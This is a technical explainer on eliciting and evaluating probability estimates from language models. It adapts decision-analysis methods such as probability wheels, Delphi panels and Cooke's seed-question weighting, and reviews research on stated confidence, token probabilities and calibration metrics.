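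Structuring also means splitting up a question that depends on other uncertain events. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend this especially for rare events, because people can't judge tiny probabilities directly. Suppose an accident requires three things to go wrong, with probabilities of 1 in 20, then 1 in 50 given the first, then 1 in 10 given the first two. The accident then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each of the three numbers is easier to judge and check than the final one, but their errors multiply, so if all three are too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of eight.

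### Conditioning: evidence before numbers

People tend to judge a case by its own details and neglect how similar cases turned out. Staël von Holstein and Matheson thought this might be the most important error in intuitive judgment. Their interviewers therefore ask for the average of a reference class, such as the sales of comparable products, and then ask how well the specific information predicts differences within that class. The less well it predicts them, the closer the estimate should move to the average.

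Interviewers also guard against anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. They ask the expert to imagine that an extreme outcome has happened and to explain how it came about. The explanations reveal knowledge and hidden assumptions that the first estimate left out.

An overseer can write a prompt that gives the base rate and the evidence about the case, then requests the strongest reasons for each outcome, and only then requests the number. The order matters because a number that the model writes first can't depend on reasons it writes afterwards. Reasoning models normally work through some reasons before answering, but they can't use a base rate that exists only in the overseer's records unless the prompt includes it.

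### Encoding with wheels and quantiles

SRI's favourite tool was the probability wheel, a disc with a pointer and two sectors, one orange and one blue. The interviewer asks whether the expert would rather bet on the event or on the pointer landing in orange, and changes the size of the orange sector until the expert doesn't care which. If that happens when 30% of the disc is orange, the expert's probability for the event is 30%. The method works best between 10% and 90%, since people can't tell very thin sectors apart.

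For a model, the wheel becomes a series of comparisons in text: is the event more or less likely than drawing an orange ball from an urn with 30 orange balls in 100? Halving the remaining range each time, seven comparisons narrow the probability to within one percentage point. Each comparison should run in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't serve as anchors. Contradictory answers are informative too, because they show that the model has no stable number to report. (Bets also serve to test a stated probability against behaviour, and prompt formats for a single stated probability are a subject of their own.)

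For an uncertain quantity, such as next year's number of security incidents, analysts elicit quantiles. The quantity has a 5% chance of falling below its 5% quantile, and the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile should contain the true value 90% of the time. SRI's interval technique finds quantiles by dividing the range of outcomes in two and moving the dividing point until the expert is equally willing to bet on either part. The first division gives the median, and dividing each part again in the same way gives the quartiles.

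Starting with the median is a mistake, because experts then adjust too little from it. In the manual's sample interview, a marketing man gave quartiles that implied a 50% chance of selling between 1,000 and 1,400 machines and a 25% chance of selling fewer than 1,000. When the interviewer checked with the wheel, the man's answers implied a 35% chance of selling fewer than 1,000. For both people and models, it is safer to ask for the probabilities of several scattered values, including extremes, and build the distribution from those.

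### Language models as sources of statistical priors

Statisticians also elicit whole distributions, such as priors. A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data come in, and a good one reduces how much data is needed. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) obtained priors from language models for simple linear models that predict medical outcomes. For each input, such as the number of previous infections, the researchers asked the language model for the mean and standard deviation of the weight the linear model should give it. They repeated this with 100 rephrasings of the task and mixed the 100 bell curves into one prior.

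The hardest test used private data that no language model could have memorized. The data covered 371 days from 78 people with dementia, with each day labelled for whether the person had a urinary tract infection. The elicited priors beat an uninformative one at every amount of training data. With elicited priors and about 15 labels, the linear model matched the best accuracy that the uninformative prior reached 220 days later in the study.

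Better predictions don't show that the stated spreads are right. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, adapted the method to 2,096 correlations between real variables, using GPT-4o. The model's 95% ranges contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time. In 74% of cases the model gave the same standard deviation, 0.1. They traced this to the model treating the spread as sampling noise in a sample of 100, for which 1/√100 = 0.1. They got 89.2% coverage by building the distribution from token probabilities and tuning its width on 300 other correlations with known values.

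Staël von Holstein and Matheson warned against such questions in 1978. They wrote that people will supply the mean and standard deviation of a named distribution but usually don't understand the full implications. In *elicito*, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) similarly write that human experts often know observable quantities better than a statistical model's parameters. Their software can derive a prior from quartiles of the outcome. Someone eliciting a prior from a language model could likewise ask how many of 100 patients with three previous infections will have another, instead of asking for a weight.

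Capstick and colleagues also found that the prior elicited from a model may differ from the one it uses to make predictions. They had GPT-3.5-turbo make predictions directly and worked out which weights would have produced them. On all five medical data sets, the distribution of these weights differed from the elicited prior.

### Verifying

In the last stage, the interviewer plots the answers as a curve and looks for implications that the expert would reject, such as two separate peaks. They then offer the expert pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right.

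We can check a model's probabilities for consistency. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a bill can't be more likely to pass by 1 June than by 1 December. Comparing time periods is especially useful, because Staël von Holstein and Matheson noticed that people may give similar probabilities to a war within a month and a war within a year. Each question needs its own conversation, since a model with its earlier answers in context can adjust the new ones to fit. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model that gives every event 50% would pass the first check.

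SRI preferred to train experts rather than correct their numbers, partly because an expert would object to having the numbers changed. This problem doesn't arise with models, so an overseer with enough past outcomes can freely recalibrate a model's probabilities.

### Combining several experts

One expert may be wrong in ways that no interview reveals, so analysts often consult several. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise. Staël von Holstein and Matheson found open discussion more useful, provided that each expert had first given a distribution alone. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion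 would hold.

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their measured performance instead of asking them to agree. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and also for seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give an example with ten seed questions. If the expert's 90% ranges are right, about one true value should fall outside them. The chance of three or more misses is 0.07, and the chance of five or more is 0.002. The expert's statistical accuracy score is a probability of this kind, a p-value, that also takes account of whether true values fall above or below the median. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and experts below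 a cutoff get zero weight.

Many experts score poorly when their probabilities are tested. Across 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of nine experts received no weight. The combination of the other two scored 0.928 for accuracy, compared with 0.044 for an equal-weight average of all nine. This comparison favors the weighted combination, because the same 13 seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the result.

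Seed questions carry over well to language models. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. The experts in the 33 studies answered between 7 and 17 seed questions each, but a model can answer hundreds. The answers must not be in the model's training data, so the overseer needs unpublished results or events after the training cutoff. The seeds also have to resemble the real questions. Colson and Cooke exclude almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in the expert's own field. A new version of a model needs a new test, since its predecessor's record may not apply to it.

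How an overseer combines ranges also matters. Suppose one model's range for a failure rate is 10% to 20% and another's is 40% to 50%. Averaging the endpoints gives 25% to 35%, a range to which both models assign very low probability. Averaging the distributions gives roughly 10% to 50%, which still reflects the disagreement. Colson and Cooke found that averaging quantiles, as the first method does, substantially worsened performance in real studies.

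### Scalable Delphi: a panel of model personas

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026). In *Scalable Delphi*, they replaced both the experts and the mediator with language models. Each panel consists of five copies of one model with different instructions. For cybersecurity, the personas are a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, the mediator summarizes the answers anonymously, and each persona then revises its estimate.

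To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of hacking and defence tasks with published success rates for AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and averaged the five estimates. They ran only one round, so they tested the personas and the briefing but not the Delphi feedback.

| Benchmark | Agents | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Mean error of the two models, in points | Error of guessing the average |
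|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10, on 3 task types | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 are impressive, but the one for BountyBench is high partly because agents fix security holes far more often than they detect them, a difference that is easy to predict. Guessing the average for each task type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within task types, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

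Lorenz and Fritz also report Murphy's terms, which for the pooled benchmarks are REL = 0.006, RES = 0.040 and UNC = 0.163. These give a skill score of about 0.21. The panel assigns one probability to all the tasks an agent attempts on a benchmark (or, on BountyBench, to all the tasks of one type). The resolution therefore comes from telling strong agents from weak ones, not from predicting which individual tasks will succeed.

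Each persona also gave a plausibility range, and these ranges were much worse than the point estimates. They contained the true rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated intervals. If we treated them as 90% ranges, a persona whose ranges contained the true value on four of ten seed questions would get a p-value of about 0.0001 on a simple count of misses.

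The persona results also show why five samples from one model can't replace five experts. In the first round of a study of ransomware risk, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Close agreement in the final round is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty instead.

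The ransomware study also contained a question that failed the clarity test. Its worksheet gave a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and the question was about the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts estimated the mean among victims who pay, with a median of $550,000 for the least capable AI. In each model panel, four of the five personas started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, and the panel medians were $180,000 and $175,000. After Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question covered only victims who pay, both medians rose to $575,000.

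Before that correction, feedback had made one panel worse. Only one Claude Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as the humans did, and it answered $575,000. When the mediator reported one notably higher estimate, the persona cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The cause of the panel's error, the multiplication by 30%, was absent from the panel's written reasons, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the models' reasoning traces.

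### Testing estimates of rates that nobody can observe

No one can look up the chance that a certain kind of attacker breaches a certain kind of hospital the way they can look up a benchmark success rate. Lorenz and Fritz propose two tests that any reliable estimator of such probabilities must pass. It must be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that someone can check, and its estimates must respond properly to evidence. Agreement with human experts and sensible reasoning count as further support, but not as proof.

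For the evidence test, they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only the numbers. The correlations fell to 0.30 within task types on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are expected here because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of those that remain, so a panel that guesses near the average will guess low for strong agents and high for weak ones. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names. Memorized results don't seem to explain this improvement, because the models' errors on Cybench were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large when they had to recall the success rates without any context.

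The approach is sound, but the proxies are easier to estimate than the quantities that matter. Most hidden success rates lay between others that the panel could see. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent was better than every agent shown. Risk estimates for future AI systems mostly require this kind of extrapolation, and the panels disagreed on them. In the ransomware study, the panels estimated how many criminal groups there would be, from a baseline of 10, if attackers had the most capable AI considered. The median was 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the humans and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1.

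An average error of five points on rates that are often in the tens of percent can't show whether a model can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 2,000. To test that, the seed questions would have to be about rare events too. A company with logs of 10 million past conversations could search them for a failure that occurs about once in 100,000, find around 100 cases, and use the measured rate as the answer to a seed question.

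The evidence test could also be stricter, by checking the size of a change as well as its direction. When Lorenz and Fritz gave a GPT-5.1 panel new observations of the ice sheets, its median forecasts of the sheets' contribution to sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%, but they don't claim this was the right amount. For some evidence, simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the change should be. Suppose a model puts the rate of dangerous medical advice at 1 in 2,000 and then learns that auditors have read 30,000 random conversations without finding a case. It should lower its estimate sharply, because at its original rate the auditors would have found about 15.

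## Asking the model to state a probability

A stated probability can cost as little as a few extra tokens, but its quality depends heavily on how the overseer asks for it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the main formats on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These were the calibration errors (ECE) for GPT-3.5:

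| Format | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, one guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One reply, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| One reply, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One reply, worded confidence | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Answer first, probability in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and answer first, probability in a second reply | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

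### One reply or two

With a single guess, asking for the answer and its probability in one reply gave lower error on all three tests than asking in two. However, using two replies keeps the answer fixed. Rewording a one-reply prompt may change the model's answer as well as its confidence, in which case the two probabilities are for different target events. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that most studies that vary the prompt have this problem. An overseer judging existing work, such as code an agent has already written, needs a separate request anyway.

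The second request can continue the conversation or start a new one. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried starting a new conversation because people often find other people's errors more easily than their own. Of the formats they tested, this gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over a plain request, although no format was best in every case. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) studies this overconfidence by presenting the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or inside the user's message. A new conversation that doesn't say who wrote the answer is therefore the safer default.

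### Numbers or words

Some prompts ask for a phrase instead of a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), and prints the range beside each phrase. If the prompt gives no ranges, somebody has to assign a probability to each phrase later. Tian and colleagues tried using the phrase's average reading in a survey of 123 people, and then the share of answers that were correct when the model chose that phrase. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the second method cut ECE from 0.148 to 0.028, but it is a form of recalibration and would work for numbers too.

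Numbers did about as well as words in these tests, and they are better for oversight because a 99% threshold can't be applied if the highest phrase covers everything from 90% up. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble keeping their confidence stable when they had to choose among phrases.

### Several candidates, or a full distribution

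Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, gave the lowest error in the table on all three tests, although the gain on TriviaQA was small. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The extra guesses mostly improved calibration. On SciQ, going from one guess to four cut GPT-3.5's ECE by more than two thirds but barely changed how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The extra guesses are therefore less useful to an overseer who plans to recalibrate anyway.

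A full distribution covers every possible answer, and its probabilities sum to one. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. An open question needs a category for answers not listed, as in 85% for Astana, 10% for Almaty and 5% for any other city.

The overseer can also check the total, which may be less than 100% but shouldn't be more if only one guess can be right. If the total is 120%, the overseer can divide each number by 1.2, but should keep the originals to track how often this happens, because a model that often exceeds 100% is not treating the answers as alternatives. The guesses may also overlap. Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so a model could split its probability between the two names. The overseer should then add the two numbers.

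### Reasoning before the number

Decision analysts ask for reasons before numbers, but the evidence that this helps language models is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that chain of thought did not noticeably improve calibration. Xiong and colleagues found that in one case reasoning made GPT-4 much more accurate without making its confidence informative. With reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school maths problems (GSM8K) right and stated 100% confidence every time. This gave it an ECE of only 0.064 but zero resolution, because its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

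Newer models give a cleaner test because developers can set how much they reason. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 private multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Raising effort from low to standard seems to help, but raising it further made no clear difference.

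Asking a model for its confidence alongside a chain of thought can also change the chain and lower accuracy in mathematics, according to evidence cited in *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This is another reason to let the model finish its answer before asking for its confidence.

### A sample prompt

The following prompt rates an existing answer in a fresh conversation:

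> Below are a question and a proposed answer. Estimate the probability that the proposed answer is correct.
>
> Question: What is the capital of Kazakhstan?
>
> Proposed answer: Astana
>
> The answer is correct if it names the same city as the official answer key. On past questions of this type, 70% of proposed answers were correct.
>
> First give the strongest reason to believe the answer and the strongest reason to doubt it, and name the most likely alternative. Then choose a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainly wrong and 100 means certainly correct. Of all the answers to which you give 80, about 80% should turn out to be correct.
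>
> End with one line of JSON, replacing N with your number: {"probability": N}

The base rate should come from the overseer's own records, and the prompt should leave it out if there are none. The prompt uses the letter N instead of a sample number because a sample number may pull the model's answers toward it. The ConfidenceBench prompt, for example, includes a sample reply with the value 75.

### From GPT-3 to current models

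In 2022 it was not obvious that a model could state a probability for its own answers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the stated probabilities had a better Brier score than the token probabilities of the answers (0.220 against 0.374). On multiplication and division, the token probabilities were better (0.104 against 0.155). The choice of confidence words hardly mattered, and GPT-3 learned to express its confidence slightly better with "john", "sam" and "matt" than with "low", "medium" and "high".

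A year later, Tian and colleagues showed that chat models could state useful probabilities without special training. Stated probabilities often had half the ECE of what they call the model's conditional probabilities. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated probabilities and 0.078 for conditional probabilities. Most of the chat models didn't return token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probabilities from ten sampled answers. They were therefore comparing stated probability with sampling consistency. After they rescaled both using known outcomes, sampling had a slightly better Brier score on TriviaQA (0.077 against 0.084) and stated probability had a better one on SciQ (0.165 against 0.186).

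Xiong and colleagues got worse results. The models they tested mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.63. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five samples as the measure of confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a single probability stated after reasoning. Sampling helped most in arithmetic, raising AUROC on GSM8K from 0.55 to 0.93. Asking for several guesses in one response matched sampling on ECE but had a lower AUROC. Tian and colleagues tested only factual questions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

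Newer models are better on average, but some are still badly overconfident. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But Gemini Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude 76%, so Gemini Pro's skill score is about 0.28 and Claude's about 0.44. Both scores may overstate the models' skill, because a quarter of the questions are unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and a model gains resolution just by recognizing them.

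*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited how models answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average probability of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, as in the earlier example, an overseer who believed the 98% would release every answer without review and lose about $18 per answer, while reviewing them all would cost $5 per answer. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

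Stated probabilities can be informative even for problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its stated chances distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had left out every problem it gave less than a 50% chance.

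### Clumping

Models asked for a probability from 0 to 100 use only a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences (the SST-2 test set) as positive or negative and give a probability for each label. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its probabilities were exactly 95%. Turning on reasoning didn't solve the problem.

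Larger commercial models do the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78 to 92% of replies in each of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% in 68% of its replies and was right in 79% of those. In three small reasoning models, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found fewer than 5% of stated values below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. (The clustering also persisted when they trained a model to state better numbers.)

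When a model states the same probability for many answers, recalibration can correct that probability, but no threshold can separate the answers. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the effect by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, with the least confident answers rejected first. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

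Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUARC), where higher is better. Clumped values leave wide gaps between the points, and the area depends on how the software fills them. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next threshold. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, as if accuracy rose gradually. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when everything has been rejected, so the last line can climb a long way with no data behind it. The invented record of 1,000 answers shows what this can do:

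| Method | AUARC, stepwise | AUARC, linear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.740 | 0.845 |
| B | 0.826 | 0.877 |
| Constant 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.850 |

When straight lines join the points on each curve, the constant forecast beats method A, even though it can't distinguish between answers. Its curve has only one real point, 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, and it wins because of the line drawn from there to 100%.

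Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Averaged over four classification tasks, agreement among four samples scored 0.808 with linear interpolation, the best of five methods, and 0.683 with stepwise interpolation, the worst. Token probabilities rarely tie, so they scored 0.723 with both. Stepwise interpolation penalizes ties a little too much, since an overseer could reject part of a clump of tied answers at random and get some of the improvement between two thresholds. But accuracy would rise less than it does under linear interpolation, and within the most confident clump it wouldn't rise at all.

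### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", the software has drawn the 9 from a probability distribution over possible first digits. The written number shows only the digit that was drawn. Suppose the first digit was 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.1. Taking the middle of each range of ten (95%, 85% and 55%) gives

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

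Another answer might also read "95", but with the model giving the first digit 9 a probability of 0.99. Its weighted confidence would then be close to 0.95, so the two answers would no longer be tied.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also use the second digit, multiplying the expected first digit by ten and adding the expected second digit. In the example, if the expected second digit is 5, the result is again 88, from 10 × (0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5) + 5. The formula is approximate because the interface returns second-digit probabilities only for the first digit that the model wrote. Lin, Hilton and Evans had used a similar idea in 2022, averaging GPT-3's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

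On SST-2, digit weighting increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. The overseer who wanted 98% accuracy now had to reject 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four tasks, stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated probabilities, which takes four times as much compute. But the model was about as miscalibrated as before (ECE of 0.234 against 0.235). Asking for two guesses did better on both ECE (0.202) and AUROC (0.689 against 0.670).

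Digit weighting requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't return. It also has to match how the model splits numbers into tokens. If "95" is a single token, the overseer can average over whole numbers instead of digits. A reply of "100" needs its own rule, because a program that reads only the first digit would treat it as a number from 10 to 19.

### Sensitivity to scale and wording

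Replies still cluster on a few values when the scale is shorter. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched Qwen3-32B to a scale of 0 to 9, the five most common values covered 99% of replies, up from 92%, and AUARC hardly changed. In Dai and Wang's tests, a scale of 0 to 20 slightly improved GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency, from 0.92 to 0.95. This measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers given the difficulty of the task. Dropping the finer steps loses little information, since 89 to 97% of the values on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five.

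Unusual scales make the answers worse. With a scale of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69 because the model kept to the top of the range. With a scale of 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies were well outside the permitted range.

Rewording the request for confidence affects a model's stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports a robustness score for stated confidence of 0.913 after rewording the confidence request and 0.986 after rewording the answer request.

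Changing the whole format has a much larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals: a number from 0 to 100, five worded classes, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The signals barely correlated, at 0.13 between number and words, −0.07 between number and choice, and 0.25 between words and choice. This is partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly they can correlate with the other signals. But the model also contradicted itself, passing on 26.8% of the questions for which it had stated at least 90%, even though answering scores better on average than passing whenever the probability of being right is above two thirds.

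An overseer should choose the prompt format by experiment. A reasonable plan is to have the model rate the same few hundred answers, whose outcomes are known, with several prompts and keep the prompt with the best Brier score. The final score has to come from new questions, because the best of several prompts will have done well on the first set partly by luck.

### Missing and unparsable replies

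Some replies contain no usable number. The model may refuse, run out of tokens, or write "fairly sure". It may also write "1" on a 0–100 scale, which could mean 1% or certainty. Discarding these replies introduces selection bias, because models don't fail at random. On ConfidenceBench, refusals were concentrated in questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most were for copyright reasons. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time overall.

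Scoring only the replies that give a number can make a method look better or worse than it is, depending on the measure. If the model had refused to give a number for the 200 answers that Method B rates at 0.40, dropping them would improve B's Brier score from 0.168 to 0.153, because they are the hardest fifth of the record. But B's skill score would fall from 0.20 to 0.09, because this is the group that B distinguished best from the rest.

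ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep such replies in the record and score them as a random guess with 25% confidence, which suits questions with four options. For other tasks, the overseer can substitute the base rate, fixed in advance, and report the number of failures separately. In live use, an answer without a readable probability should go to a reviewer. It is also possible to exclude the failures openly, as *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* does. Four of Fable 5's 122 scored answers in the buried condition had no numeric confidence, too few to change its accuracy by more than about three points. But the plot of how confident the six labs' models were when wrong leaves out 14 wrong answers for the same reason.

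### What to record

Someone repeating the elicitation needs more than the prompt:

- the exact model version, the provider and the date, since a provider can change a model or its settings
- the temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and any system prompt
- the full text of every request, including what the second request showed of the first reply
- the scale, and the probability assigned to each phrase if the model chose among phrases
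- the number of runs per question and the rule for combining them
- each rated answer and the method of grading it (Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the TriviaQA answers because GPT-3.5 often disagreed with a human grader)
- every raw reply, including failures, with the code that extracted the numbers and the rule for replies it couldn't read

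## Reading the model's token probabilities

Users of open-weight models, or of the few commercial interfaces that still return logprobs, can read token probabilities from the same run that produces the answer, with almost no extra computation.

### Four quantities

In a multiple-choice question, a single token, the option letter, can be the whole answer. The model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, so some of it goes to tokens that aren't letters, such as "The". Dividing by the letters' total corrects for this:

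P(A, given one of the options) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)).

If the letters A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the total is 0.80, and the normalized probability of A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

For a free-text answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ to a question x, the likelihood of the string is the product

L = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The length-normalized likelihood of an answer with n tokens and likelihood L is L^(1/n), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.54 and a length-normalized likelihood of 0.73. Interfaces return the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, here −0.105 and −0.511. Their sum is −0.616, and exp(−0.616) = 0.54. Their average is −0.308, and exp(−0.308) = 0.73.

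Some researchers instead use the arithmetic mean, which is 0.75 here. A single improbable token lowers it much less. If nine tokens have probability 1.00 and the tenth has 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.63.

The fourth quantity, P(True), needs a second request. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Then

P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)).

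If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.08, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space before it, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) recommends adding up the probabilities of the common variants. Like digit weighting, P(True) uses the model's distribution over possible replies to a question about correctness. String likelihoods only measure how likely the model is to write a certain text.

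### Why a likely string isn't a likely truth

A correct answer usually has several wordings, and the model's probability for that answer is split among them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these strings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The model then gives the right answer 99% of the time, but the string "Paris" scores only 0.50. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would fix this, but nobody can list them all. Lettered options avoid the problem because an answer such as "B" has only one form.

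Length normalization doesn't solve this problem either, and it can hide uncertainty. If a model's whole answer is a name with a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.60. But when the model puts the same name, still at 0.60, in a sentence with nine other tokens, each at 0.99, the length-normalized likelihood is 0.94, even though those nine tokens carry no information about whether the name is right.

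Some strings are likely for reasons unrelated to truth. "You can't teach an old dog new tricks", a wrong option in TruthfulQA, is likely because people repeat the saying. The order of the words in the prompt also affects the probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (2025), GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options whatever likelihoods the prompt implied, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

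### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them without post-training. When the prompt labelled the answer options with letters, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated across BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

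For open questions, P(True) on the model's own answers was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no examples. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the average answer. The examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

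Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, a method related to the hidden-state probe. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on Lambada, a test of completing passages. The Brier score on Lambada was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

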